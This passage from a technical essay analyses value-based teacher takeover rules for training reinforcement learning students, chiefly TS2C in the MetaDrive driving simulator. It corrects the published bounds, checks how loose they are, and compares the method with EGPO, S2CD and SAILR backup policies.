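At ε = 0, the mixture would never do worse than the teacher. This is a familiar principle in reinforcement learning. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024), which trains driving students with a teacher from a simpler simulator, derives it for updates to a single policy. Performance does not fall if the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at least zero in the states it visits. A positive ε weakens this guarantee so that the student can try actions that look slightly worse.

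The argument gives no upper bound on the mixture's return. Every student step with a negative gap adds to the return, so in the driving example, the mixture gains 2 (discounted) over the teacher each time the student overtakes.

The main text of the paper has 1−β in place of 1−p, through the same mistake as in the disagreement theorem. The proof applies the limit ε to every step, including the teacher's own steps, where the gap is above ε by definition. With 1−β, the theorem is false. In one counterexample, twenty states are equally likely at every step whatever the agent does, so an action affects only the immediate reward. Action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The teacher always picks A. The student picks B 5% of the time in nineteen of the states and always in the twentieth.

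The value gap is 0.05 in nineteen states and 1 in the twentieth. At ε = 0.05, the teacher takes over only in the twentieth, so p is 5% and β is about 51%, as in the earlier twenty-state example. With γ = 0.99, the teacher's return is 100 and the mixture's is 95.25. The loss of 4.75 exceeds the printed formula's limit of 2.44. It equals the corrected limit, (1−p)ε/(1−γ), so that limit cannot be any tighter in general.

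The error is usually optimistic in this way. A large value gap requires a sizeable difference between the two policies, so β tends to exceed p.

The paper's appendix restates the theorem with a permitted loss of ε/(1−γ), without the factor of 1−p. That version is correct because 1−p is never more than 1, and it is nearly as strong when takeovers are rare. At p = 5%, it overstates the permitted loss by about 5%.

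Either way, the limit is relative to the teacher. A worse teacher lowers the guaranteed return one for one, even though the paper's abstract describes a safety guarantee "without being affected by the teacher's own performance". *RAPID* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, makes this dependence explicit. To compare the student with the best possible policy, it adds the teacher's shortfall to the student's shortfall relative to the teacher.

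A teacher's return on the student's task can be poor for reasons unrelated to its skill. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* also limits how far the mixture's return can deviate from the teacher's, though its teacher takes over in response to immediate safety costs instead of value gaps. That teacher learned in a simpler environment and was rewarded only for moving, so staying close to its return is useful only if moving also earns a good return in the new task.

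### How much loss the published settings permit

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2, the permitted loss is 1.2/0.01 = 120, and it falls to 114 if the teacher acts on 5% of steps. Whether this loss is large depends on the rewards available.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the driving simulator in which Xue and colleagues ran most of their experiments. Its documentation, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, includes the reward code. The car earns a reward of 1 for each metre of progress, plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. Xue and colleagues add 20 when it arrives.

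Peng and colleagues used the same simulator, so their results give a rough estimate of a typical drive. Their expert earned a total undiscounted reward of about 392 per drive, and their student drove at about 27.5 km/h, close to the expert's speed. These figures imply a route of roughly 360 metres.

The discounted return also depends on how long a step lasts, and sources differ on this. ALF, a reinforcement learning library that can load MetaDrive, uses 0.1 seconds per action. Peng and colleagues equate about 200,000 steps with 11 hours of driving, which implies about 0.2 seconds per step.

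| Length of one step | Discounted return at 27.5 km/h | Discounted return at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | about 79 | about 190 |
| 0.2 seconds | about 144 | about 264 |

With steps of 0.1 seconds, a typical teacher earns about 79, so the theorem guarantees only that the mixture earns at least 79 − 120 = −41, which is less than the 0 a parked car earns. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the theorem guarantees 24 out of 144. The guaranteed return would be substantial only if the teacher drove the whole route at close to the simulated car's speed limit, which no realistic teacher does in traffic.

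A threshold of ε = 1.2 lets the student give up the equivalent of 1.2 metres of progress on every step, but at 27.5 km/h the car covers only 0.76 metres in a 0.1-second step. In general, the guaranteed return is above zero only if (1−p)ε is smaller than the teacher's average discounted reward per step. To guarantee 90% of a return of 79, ε would have to be about 0.08, or one-fifteenth of the published setting.

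At these settings, the theorem is very weak evidence that the mixture drives well, so the case for the rule's safety in MetaDrive depends on experiments. This does not mean that the mixture drives badly. The worst case requires a student that loses nearly 1.2 on every step, which a driving student could not do for long because it would soon have no return left to lose.

### From return to safety costs

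Xue and colleagues extend the result to safety by treating harm as a negative reward. Let *c* be the cost of a step, which in MetaDrive is 1 for a crash or for leaving the road, and let *C*(π) be the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π. The combined reward is

$$\hat r = r - \eta c,$$

where η sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth. The rule now uses the teacher's values for this combined reward, and the combined return of any policy is $J(\pi)-\eta C(\pi)$. Putting that into the corrected theorem gives

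$$J(\pi_b)-\eta C(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi_t)-\eta C(\pi_t)-\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

and solving for the mixture's cost gives the corrected form of their Corollary 3.5:

$$C(\pi_b) \;\le\; C(\pi_t)+\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{\eta(1-\gamma)}+\frac{J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

The paper again writes β instead of p. Its appendix also writes the combined reward as *r* + ηc, but the minus sign in the main text is correct. A plus sign would turn the result into a lower limit on cost.

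The last term makes this a weak safety guarantee. Suppose the teacher's expected cost is 1, η is 10, γ is 0.99, ε is 0.1 and takeovers are rare enough to ignore p. If the mixture earns the same reward as the teacher, its expected cost can be at most 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If it earns 40 more, the limit rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Every extra 10 units of reward raise the limit by one crash. The limit is therefore loosest when the student has found a much more rewarding way to drive, which might well be faster and riskier.

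Xue and colleagues describe this term as a trade-off between safety and exploration that η can adjust. A larger η shrinks both extra terms and makes the rule stricter at a fixed ε, because the value gap of a risky move grows with η. But as η grows, the limit approaches the teacher's own cost, so a teacher that crashes often provides little protection at any setting. A rule that compared only expected costs would not have the last term, though its limit would still start from the teacher's cost.

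The published threshold is also too large for this result. At ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the middle term is about 120/η. Keeping it to one crash requires an η of about 120, which makes a crash as bad as losing 120 metres of progress. That may be a sensible penalty, but it is more than the entire discounted return of a typical drive with steps of 0.1 seconds.

### Is this guarantee tighter than the disagreement rule's?

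Xue and colleagues argue that the value-based rule has a better guarantee than the disagreement rule. Their bound on the loss of return grows with 1/(1−γ), whereas the bound for the disagreement rule grows with 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, the extra factor is 100. They make the same argument about safety costs, using Peng and colleagues' bound on failures for comparison.

The thresholds have different units. The value threshold ε is an amount of return, the disagreement threshold ε_a is an average log-probability, and EGPO's κ is a probability. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the disagreement rule's decisions unchanged, and its limit grows tenfold along with the returns. Under the value rule, all the gaps grow tenfold, so the same ε triggers far more takeovers. The rule is therefore much stricter, even though ε/(1−γ) is unchanged.

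A longer horizon can also widen value gaps, because moving γ closer to 1 makes an action's consequences count for longer. If ε stays fixed while γ changes, the rules being compared therefore differ in strictness.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) provides a clean example of a disagreement bound. It converts a trained policy into a readable list of rules and then asks how much return the conversion can lose. If the list picks a different action from a deterministic teacher in a fraction *x* of the states the teacher visits, the loss is at most

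$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,x}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here *x* is a pure number. With $R_{\max}=1$ and γ = 0.99, disagreement in 1% of states and a value rule with ε = 2 each allow a loss of up to 200. We can't say which limit is tighter without deciding how much return a given amount of disagreement is worth.

It is possible to put the two kinds of rule on the same scale. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so that no two actions differ in value by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the policies are a distance *D* apart in some state, the value gap there is at most

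$$\frac{D}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The value rule would need an ε of this size to allow every student that stays within distance *D* of its teacher, whatever the task. Its permitted loss would then be $D R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which has the same squared factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the disagreement rule's loss because ε already contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

*RAPID* converts action error into lost return by assuming that the teacher's action value changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the action. An error can then reduce that value by at most *L* times the size of the error. *L* can be very large in a task where a small steering error can end in a crash.

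The value rule does, however, give the student more freedom for the same guarantee. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 without knowing anything about the task, a disagreement rule has to keep the policies within a distance of 0.002 of each other everywhere, which is the difference between a 50/50 choice and a 50.1/49.9 one. A value rule with ε = 0.1 gives the same guarantee but lets the student behave completely differently from the teacher wherever little is at stake according to the teacher's values.

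Imitation learning theory calls tasks with little at stake in this sense *μ-recoverable*, meaning that a single wrong action loses at most μ when the expert acts from then on. For example, a driver can recover from drifting slightly within the lane but not from going over a cliff. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), the general limit on the loss is a measure of disagreement multiplied by *H*, the number of steps in an episode. If the task is μ-recoverable, μ replaces *H*. An imitation learner gets this second limit only if the task happens to be recoverable, whereas the value rule enforces a very similar condition by blocking student moves that would lose more than ε even if the teacher then took over.

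For safety costs, the comparison can go either way. Let *q* be the largest probability that Peng and colleagues' teacher takes an unsafe action at any step, and let *K* be the size of the largest set of actions that the teacher accepts in a state. Their limit on the expected discounted number of failures is

$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\kappa}+\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With *q* = 0.001, κ = 0.05, *K* = 1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12. In Corollary 3.5, ε = 1.2 and η = 10 also give a middle term of about 12, to which the teacher's own cost and the difference in returns are added. If the teacher never takes an unsafe action, *q* is 0 and Peng and colleagues' limit falls to zero, but the value rule's limit stays above zero because ε still allows the student some losses. The disagreement rule therefore looks better, at least on paper, when the teacher is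 very safe, while the value rule is more attractive when the teacher is too flawed for its habits to serve as the standard.

### One student action, then the teacher for ever

*RAPID* interprets the value gap as the value lost by taking the student's action once and following the teacher from then on. But if the rule lets the student act now, the student will probably act on the next step too.

A two-step shortcut shows why this matters. Without discounting, the teacher's usual route is worth 5 and the shortcut is worth 10. The shortcut takes one move to enter and another to continue from the halfway point. The teacher does not know how to use it, so if the teacher took control halfway, it would turn back and end up with 3.

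The student proposes to enter the shortcut. The teacher's state value is 5 and its action value for entering is 3, so the value gap is 2. At a threshold of ε = 1, the teacher takes over and the car goes the usual way. At ε = 3, the student may enter. At the halfway point, the teacher's state value is 3 and its action value for continuing is 10, because continuing completes the shortcut. The gap is −7, so the rule would allow this move at any positive threshold, but at ε = 1 the student never reaches the halfway point.

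The performance difference lemma gives the correct result for the whole trip. The student's two moves have advantages of −2 and +7, which add up to +5, the difference between 10 and 5. But the rule is applied to the first move before the second one has happened, and the teacher's values contain no information about what the student would do next.

A larger threshold, such as ε = 3, solves this problem, but it also lets the student make any other move that loses up to 3. Suppose the shortcut is replaced by a dead end that looks the same at the start. The teacher would again turn back halfway for a value of 3, but continuing is now worth 0. The gap is 2 for entering and 3 for continuing. Neither exceeds the threshold, so the student can continue to the end and lose 5 in total. This loss is within the theorem's limit of 6 for two student steps.

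At ε = 2.5, the rule happens to get both cases right. It allows the shortcut and stops the student halfway into the dead end, so the mixture loses only 2. But the rule can't distinguish the two cases on the first move, and nobody could choose 2.5 without already knowing where each road leads.

This problem disappears with an optimal teacher, which would finish the shortcut itself, so entering would be worth 10 by its values. The problem arises only with imperfect teachers, for which Xue and colleagues designed the rule. They write that a suboptimal teacher will not limit the agent's exploration under this rule. That is true for improvements that pay off even if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, but not in general for those that need several moves in a row.

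Overtaking is an improvement of this second kind. The driving example treated it as a single decision with a value of 7, but with steps of 0.1 seconds, passing a lorry takes dozens of decisions, starting with a slight turn of the wheel. A teacher that always follows the lorry would steer back into the lane after that turn, so its action value for the turn is likely to be slightly below its state value, however good the completed pass would be.

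In practice, the rule will probably still let the student overtake at ε = 1.2, because a tenth of a second of steering rarely loses the equivalent of 1.2 metres of progress. The student then keeps control for the next step, and the one after that. So the student is free to overtake mostly because the threshold is large compared with the effect of one short step, even if overtaking is not a good idea according to the teacher's values.

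The rule also allows a slow drift towards the edge of the road, because each step has a small gap as long as the teacher could still correct the drift with little loss. The gap becomes large only when one more student action would leave the teacher unable to recover without a serious loss. The rule can still prevent the crash at that point if the teacher is good at recovering and its values are accurate. But a teacher that drives well on its usual route may have little practice at recovering or estimating values in the unusual states a student can bring it to.

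The alternative is to value an action by what the learner will do afterwards. *UOPD* does this in its theory by using the student's own action values, and *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies when to override a human player who will still make the other moves. By that measure, entering the shortcut is worth 10 for a student that can finish it and much less for one that cannot.

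## Building the rule into training: the TS2C algorithm and its results

The value rule needs the teacher's values, but a trained driving policy usually comes without them. Xue and colleagues built the Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C) algorithm around the value rule. It first estimates the teacher's values from the teacher's driving, then trains the student with the teacher ready to take over.

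### Estimating the teacher's values

The teacher drives alone for the first 50,000 steps, or nearly three hours of driving by Peng and colleagues' conversion. TS2C adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that the car also reaches states the teacher would normally avoid. TS2C stores every step in a *replay buffer*, a collection of past experience that it samples for training.

Ten neural networks use this data to estimate the teacher's action values. They have the same structure and learn from the same data, so they differ only in their random starting weights. Waiting for the full return of every action would be slow. The networks instead learn from a target that combines the reward just received with their own current prediction for the next step:

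$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s',a').$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average prediction of the ten networks, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the noisy teacher's action there. If the car receives a reward of 1 and the average prediction is 80, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2.

Because $a'$ includes the noise, the networks estimate the return of a noisier driver than the one who later takes over. In the published settings, the noise has a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7, while MetaDrive's steering and throttle only range from −1 to 1. A driver this noisy is more likely to leave the road when near the edge, so the networks probably overestimate the danger of such positions for the actual teacher, which makes the rule more cautious there.

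The noise also weakens the theorem. With these values, its lower limit on the mixture's return is relative to the return of the noisy teacher, which could be well below that of the teacher without noise. This limit assumes that removing the noise from a single action does not make the action worse on average.

### Two triggers for a takeover

After warm-up, the student starts to drive and the teacher takes over if either of two conditions holds. With $Q_i$ for the *i*-th network, the rule is

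$$\mathcal{T}(s)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \operatorname{Mean}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}Q_i(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}Q_i(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon_1 \quad\text{or}\quad \operatorname{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}Q_i(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon_2 .$$

The gap trigger, with $\varepsilon_1=1.2$, applies the value rule using the average of the ten networks' estimates instead of exact values. The variance trigger, with $\varepsilon_2=2.5$, gives the teacher control when the networks' value estimates for the student's move differ too much. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that the student is exploring an unknown region and needs guarding.

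Suppose the networks' average estimate for the student's move is 79, roughly the value of a typical drive with steps of 0.1 seconds. If five networks predict 78 and five predict 80, the variance is 1 and the student keeps control. If five predict 77 and five predict 81, each about 2.5% from the average, the variance is 4 and the teacher takes over.

Doubling every reward doubles the gap but quadruples the variance, so anyone who moves the algorithm to a new task has to retune the thresholds on both.

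The variance trigger also relies on the teacher being the better driver in unfamiliar states. It checks only the student's action, although the networks may be just as uncertain about the teacher's action in a truly unfamiliar state. A strong teacher can probably handle many situations that did not come up during warm-up, but a weak one may do no better there than the student.

### How the student learns, and why a takeover costs it reward

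The student learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. SAC has a *critic*, a network that estimates action values, and a policy network that shifts towards actions with high estimates. It also rewards random behaviour, so the student keeps trying different actions.

Both networks train on the shared replay buffer, which holds the teacher's warm-up driving, the student's own steps and the takeovers. SAC can learn from this mix because it is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions another policy chose. The student moves towards the teacher's actions only where its critic gives them high values, because nothing in the update rewards imitation itself.

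The critic's target is

$$y' = r - \lambda\,\mathcal{T}(s') + \gamma\,Q_\psi(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_b(a'|s'), \qquad a'\sim\pi_b,$$

where $Q_\psi$ is the critic and α sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The penalty λ is 1, and the student pays it for reaching a state in which the teacher takes over.

Xue and colleagues add the penalty to reduce the number of takeovers. Fewer takeovers make β smaller, which tightens the limit on the mismatch between training and driving alone.

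The formula gives another good reason for the penalty. The next action $a'$ comes from the mixture, so the critic estimates how well the drive will go with the teacher still able to intervene. Suppose the student drifts towards the edge of the road, the teacher corrects the steering for one step, and the drive then continues normally. Without a penalty, the critic's estimate for drifting would be almost as high as for staying in lane, because the return includes the rescue. Peng and colleagues warned of this dependence on takeovers. With the penalty, the drift is penalised by 1, equivalent to about a metre of progress.

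That penalty is small for one step, but the formula applies it at every step that leads to a state under the teacher's control. After discounting, the penalty totals about 9.6 for a ten-step takeover and about 63 for a hundred-step one, which is most of the value of a typical drive. The student is therefore penalized heavily for long takeovers, whether or not its own plan was good. Xue and colleagues set λ to 1 without tuning it and say that other environments may need a different value.

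The penalty can't replace the experience that a takeover removes, because the buffer records only the action the car carried out. If the critic overrates a swerve in some state and the teacher blocks it every time, the buffer contains no example of the swerve's consequences unless the warm-up noise happened to produce a similar one. Without such an example, the critic has little data to correct its estimate. The penalty falls on the earlier action that brought the car into that state, even if that action was fine and the planned swerve was the problem. The passive learners in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments misjudged rare actions for much the same reason, though a TS2C student controls far more of its own data.

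### Does the variance trigger limit exploration?

In the published algorithm, the ten networks learn only during warm-up. If they disagree about a region at step 50,000, they will still disagree at step 200,000, no matter how often the car has been there. So the teacher keeps taking over in that region, and the penalty teaches the student to avoid it. In İlhan and colleagues' method, by contrast, a state becomes familiar as an agent trains on it.

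The variance trigger conflicts with the aim of letting the student explore freely. Under the gap trigger, the student can depart from the teacher's habits as long as the expected return doesn't fall too much. The variance trigger allows such departures only in states where the warm-up data were good enough for the networks to agree. If the best way to drive involves other states, the student may never get to practise it.

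One remedy is to keep training the ten networks while the student learns. Their training target requires only a reward, the next state and an action sampled from the teacher in that state, so they could learn from steps taken by either the teacher or the student. The student would probably gain access to unfamiliar regions gradually, starting with states close to familiar ones. This would take extra computation, and the published algorithm does not include it.

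The printed formula for training the ten networks raises another doubt about the variance trigger. Under this formula, training minimises the squared difference between the target and the *average* of the networks' predictions. Suppose the target is 79, five networks predict 69 and five predict 89. The average is 79, so the error is zero and training changes nothing, even though the variance is 100.

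In the simplest case, each network is a table with one number for every state and action. Every update then moves the ten networks' numbers by the same amount, so their disagreement never changes, however much data arrives. In real neural networks the disagreement can shrink or grow, but the formula doesn't push it down in familiar states, as fitting each network to the target separately would. Xue and colleagues write that they follow the standard procedure of a 2021 paper by Xinyue Chen and others, so the formula may be shorthand for separate fits. If it is meant literally, the variance is a poor measure of how familiar a state is.

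Xue and colleagues found that changing the variance threshold had little influence on performance. (Elsewhere in their appendix, they cite the same plot as evidence that the gap threshold matters little. The plot's caption names the variance threshold, so it probably says nothing about the gap threshold.)

The simplest explanation is that the variance trigger rarely fires. The published thresholds keep the average takeover rate below 5%, so the standard deviation of the networks' estimates must be within about 1.6 on at least 95% of steps. In that case the trigger does little to restrict or protect the student. The estimates can also be close together but wrong, since networks with the same structure and data can make the same mistake.

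However, a teacher that rarely takes over can still restrict the student strongly. If the teacher turns the car back each time it reaches the border of an unfamiliar region, takeovers are rare but the student never explores the region. Changing the threshold would still have little effect on performance if the region contained nothing worth finding. That is plausible in MetaDrive, where many of the unfamiliar states are probably off the road.

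In related work, *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains an agent that can abort an attempt and return to its starting point, using an ensemble of value networks to decide when to abort. In a gridworld, a simple maze-like test, only the optimistic way of combining the networks explored efficiently. More cautious versions failed to solve the task when the threshold was too strict. In continuous control tasks, the way the networks were combined made relatively little difference to the number of resets or the final performance. The paper suggests that the ensemble helps mainly by making less biased predictions in novel states, and that values may also generalise better across continuous states. This is consistent with TS2C's insensitivity to the variance threshold, since its tasks are also continuous. Given the gridworld result, the same may not hold for tasks with more discrete structure.

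Xue and colleagues found in ablations that the ensemble was important to performance, which suggests that its main benefit is a more reliable average for the gap trigger. Ten is also a reasonable size, judging by *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where performance improved up to about ten value networks and then levelled off. That paper uses the ensemble's lowest estimate to stop a planner from overrating its options, so the comparison with TS2C is only approximate.

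### The driving experiments

Xue and colleagues ran most of their experiments in MetaDrive, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 unseen scenes for testing, so that a student could not succeed by memorising its teacher's actions. They trained every algorithm with four random seeds. The strong, medium and weak teachers were saved at different stages of training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that learns from its own recent actions.

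TS2C students converged within 200,000 steps with all three teachers and earned more reward than their teachers in the unseen scenes. EGPO and importance advising did much worse with the medium and weak teachers, and the teacher's performance appeared to limit theirs. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures combined during training than either method. Xue and colleagues present these results as learning curves without final scores, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

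The takeover rate fell quickly once the student started driving, while EGPO's stayed high. The 5% figure is a tuning target rather than an independent finding, but the fall over time suggests the student learned to avoid takeovers. In one recorded scene, the car learned to overtake a slower vehicle under the value rule, while under a disagreement rule the teacher took control and stayed behind the slower vehicle.

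Xue and colleagues also tried teachers trained with PPO, SAC and behavioural cloning, and TS2C students outperformed all of these teachers. EGPO did very poorly with the SAC teacher, whose low randomness caused the heavy intervention mentioned earlier. TS2C is less exposed to this problem because it does not use the probability of the student's action under the teacher's policy.

It is not very surprising that the teacher's level hardly matters, because a student that controls more than 95% of its steps and learns from the environment's reward is close to an ordinary SAC learner, which has no teacher to limit it. It is more informative to ask whether the teacher helps at all.

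To test this, Xue and colleagues compared a TS2C student that had a medium teacher with SAC, PPO and behavioural cloning. The student performed better than all three and had a lower training cost than SAC and PPO. (Behavioural cloning has no training cost because it learns from recordings.) So the teacher helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from its takeovers. The TS2C student also starts with 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving in its replay buffer, while ordinary SAC starts with none. A SAC learner with the same warm-up data and no takeovers would separate the two effects, but the published ablations don't include one.

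An early PPO checkpoint hasn't finished training, so its mistakes as a teacher are probably irregular. The cautious teacher behind the lorry, by contrast, drives competently but consistently misses an opportunity. A habit of this kind caused the problem with the two-step shortcut in the previous section. Success with half-trained teachers is therefore good evidence that the rule copes with clumsy teachers, but weaker evidence that it copes with skilled ones that consistently make the same mistake.

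### Where EGPO won

Xue and colleagues also tested TS2C on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for robot control. In Pendulum, the program balances a pole. In Hopper and Walker, it controls a one-legged and a two-legged robot. TS2C outperformed SAC on all three tasks. EGPO did best on Pendulum but struggled on the other two.

Xue and colleagues explain this by the size of the action space. Pendulum has only one control, so an imperfect teacher's action is already close to the best one and the student needs only slight adjustments. A rule that keeps the student near the teacher therefore helps. In Hopper and Walker, the best action can be far from the teacher's, so the same rule is too restrictive.

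This is plausible, but it combines two explanations: the number of controls and the quality of the teacher's actions. Even with one control, a teacher can push hard in the wrong direction. If the teacher's closeness to the best action is what matters, EGPO should lose its lead on Pendulum when the teacher is much worse, and narrow the gap on Walker when the teacher is nearly perfect. That would also help in choosing between the rules, since disagreement is simpler to measure than value and doesn't require ten networks.

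### What the ablations isolate

Several differences between EGPO and TS2C could affect their comparison. EGPO uses a different student update, limits the number of takeovers, and starts learning after 10,000 steps, whereas TS2C first collects 50,000 steps from its teacher. Importance advising had the same 50,000-step warm-up as TS2C in these experiments, so a longer warm-up can't explain TS2C's lead over it.

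In the cleanest test of the value rule, Xue and colleagues replaced it with a rule based on disagreement and kept the rest of TS2C. This version performed poorly. Together with the result for importance advising, this is good evidence that comparing values produced much of the improvement in MetaDrive.

Removing the takeover penalty also hurt performance, which is consistent with the concern about students that rely on rescues. But the ablation doesn't show whether the penalty helps by reducing that reliance or by reducing the mismatch between training and driving alone.

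### A rerun with lane changes

*Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024) rebuilt TS2C on PPO as a baseline for its own method, S2CD. It tested TS2C in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, where the student chose between following, changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right. A drive was successful if the car covered one kilometre without a collision. Each method was trained with three seeds and tested on 1,200 drives per traffic density.

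| Traffic | PPO without a teacher | TS2C rebuilt on PPO | S2CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 90.00% | 91.92% | 98.75% |
| Medium density | 83.83% | 87.83% | 94.67% |
| High density | 92.83% | 93.00% | 96.83% |

TS2C beat plain PPO at every traffic density, but by at most 4 points. With 1,200 drives per method, chance can produce differences of two or three points, even without variation between training runs. The difference in safety was more consistent. TS2C's average safety cost per drive was 2.80 against PPO's 3.18 in medium traffic, and 0.75 against 3.42 in heavy traffic. This cost covers collisions and driving too close to other cars.

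The rerun does not clearly reproduce the finding that students surpass their teachers. In medium traffic, S2CD's best teacher succeeded in 91.30% of drives, and TS2C's student succeeded in 87.83%. If TS2C had the same teacher, its student did worse than its teacher.

Early in training, the teacher kept TS2C's collisions to about half as many as in most methods without a teacher, but the student did badly when tested alone. The paper attributes the student's poor results to too many takeovers, which filled the training data with good actions and left few examples of mistakes, and to the difference between the teacher's and student's policies.

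PPO makes that difference more harmful because it is designed to learn from data collected by the policy it is training. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this problem for PPO students whose teacher overwrites their actions, and corrects for it with importance sampling to make its comparisons fair. A version of TS2C built on PPO needs a similar correction, whereas the original avoids much of the problem by using SAC. The rerun is therefore reason to suspect that TS2C's advantage depends on the learning algorithm, but it is weak evidence against the value rule.

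S2CD also uses a value rule. Its teacher takes over when it estimates that its own preferred action is worth more than the student's by more than a threshold. The threshold starts close to 0, reaches 0.25 after about half of the 300,000 training steps and ends at 0.5. The teacher therefore intervenes over small differences in value early in training and only over larger ones later, while TS2C's thresholds stay fixed.

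Without this gradual loosening, S2CD's success rate in medium traffic fell from 94.67% to 80.08%, below its teacher's 91.30%. But the same schedule also phases out a term that pulls the student's policy towards the teacher's. The student may therefore have done worse because it had to keep imitating its teacher, rather than because the teacher took over too often.

Teacher quality mattered much more for S2CD than Xue and colleagues reported for TS2C. With teachers that succeeded in 91.30%, 80.67% and 66.00% of drives, the students reached 94.67%, 91.75% and 74.42%. All three surpassed their teachers, but the student with the worst teacher was about 20 percentage points behind the student with the best. S2CD's early imitation of the teacher is probably part of the reason, since TS2C has no imitation term.

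Another recent result suggests that the cap Xue and colleagues observed on students trained with disagreement rules in MetaDrive may not be universal. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* uses EGPO as a baseline on a highway task and cites Xue and colleagues' theory, but does not run TS2C. In medium traffic, the teacher earned an average reward of 30.37 and the EGPO student earned 44.55. If EGPO used this teacher, its student far surpassed it, though the teacher's mismatched training had left a lot of room for improvement.

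### Using the value networks to choose between two helpers

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adapts TS2C's ensemble of value networks to decide whether a learning car should execute a human supervisor's action. The supervisor decides when to take over, and the method has no variance trigger. After a takeover, the car executes the human's action only if its average estimated value exceeds that of an action from a standard traffic model by at least a small threshold. This protects the learner from a tired or distracted human.

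The learner in this system trains without the environment's reward. It learns to prefer the helpers' actions over the ones they replaced. Like TS2C, the system also penalizes the learner for takeovers. In TS2C this penalty accumulates throughout a takeover, but here it applies only to the first step, so longer takeovers are not penalized more. The penalty grows with the difference between the learner's action and the helper's.

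In MetaDrive, the learner had 16.61 safety violations during training and succeeded in 85% of test drives, compared with 31% for the traffic model alone. A version without the traffic model had 39.45 violations and succeeded in 73% of drives. These figures suggest that value estimates are useful for choosing between two imperfect helpers. The evidence is limited, though, because the experimenters ran each ablation only once and didn't compare the value networks with a simpler way of choosing between the two actions.

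### What TS2C needs in order to work

TS2C needs a reward signal because both the teacher's values and the student's critic depend on it. Xue and colleagues call this the main limitation and suggest that methods for discovering skills without rewards could supply a substitute. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* removes the reward from the learner's training, but its value networks still use rewards during warm-up.

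The teacher's values must also be learnable from limited data that resembles the student's task. S2CD meets this requirement only loosely, because its value network is trained in a simple simulator, where one kilometre takes fewer than 150 steps, and is then used to evaluate actions in CARLA, where the same distance takes nearly 1,500. With S2CD's discount of 0.96, about 25 future steps matter, which is roughly 170 metres of road in the simple simulator but only 17 metres in CARLA. A lane change takes 2 steps in the simple simulator and 10 to 20 in CARLA, so the estimated value of "change lane" refers to a much larger commitment than a single CARLA step. S2CD still worked well, so rough values may be enough to rank three broad choices, though fine steering control probably needs better ones.

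All published tests of TS2C and S2CD took place in simulation. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) showed that training with takeovers is feasible on a real vehicle with a human supervisor. The car behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers, but by 80,000 steps it could complete its route without help. However, the supervisor used their own judgement to decide when to intervene, so the experiment doesn't test the value rule.

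The warm-up phase would be a particular obstacle to using TS2C on a real road. For 50,000 steps, TS2C adds large random errors to the teacher's steering, and it doesn't yet have value estimates that could trigger a correction. Less noise would make this phase safer, but it would also give the networks less training data from the dangerous states where the student will later need them most.

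## Overriding only for danger: safety costs and backup policies

TS2C compares returns, so its teacher must be able to do the task at least passably. A helper that only has to prevent harm, called a *backup policy*, can be much simpler. For example, a policy that brakes until the car stops will never reach a destination, but it can keep a student from driving off a cliff.

In 2021, Wagener and colleagues introduced SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), a training method built around a backup policy. The backup has to be reliable only from the states where runs begin, and it need not earn any reward.

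### The extra risk of one student action

SAILR must be given the set of unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground. A run that enters an unsafe state can't leave it and receives no further reward. Entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The expected discounted cost C(π) is therefore the probability that policy π ever fails, with later failures counting for less. At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen 100 steps from now counts as 0.37.

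Let $Q_c(s,a)$ be this risk if the student takes action *a* and the backup policy μ acts from then on. Let $Q_c(s,\mu)$ be the risk if the backup acts straight away. The backup takes over when

$$Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,\mu) > \varepsilon_c .$$

The left-hand side is the extra risk of letting the student make one move before the backup policy takes over. It is the value gap computed with cost instead of reward, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Unlike TS2C, SAILR checks the specific action the student proposes, so a good move the student is likely to make can't offset a swerve it is unlikely to make. The comparison doesn't use reward, and the resulting bound on harm, unlike TS2C's cost bound, has no term that grows with the student's reward.

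### Absolute limits on risk

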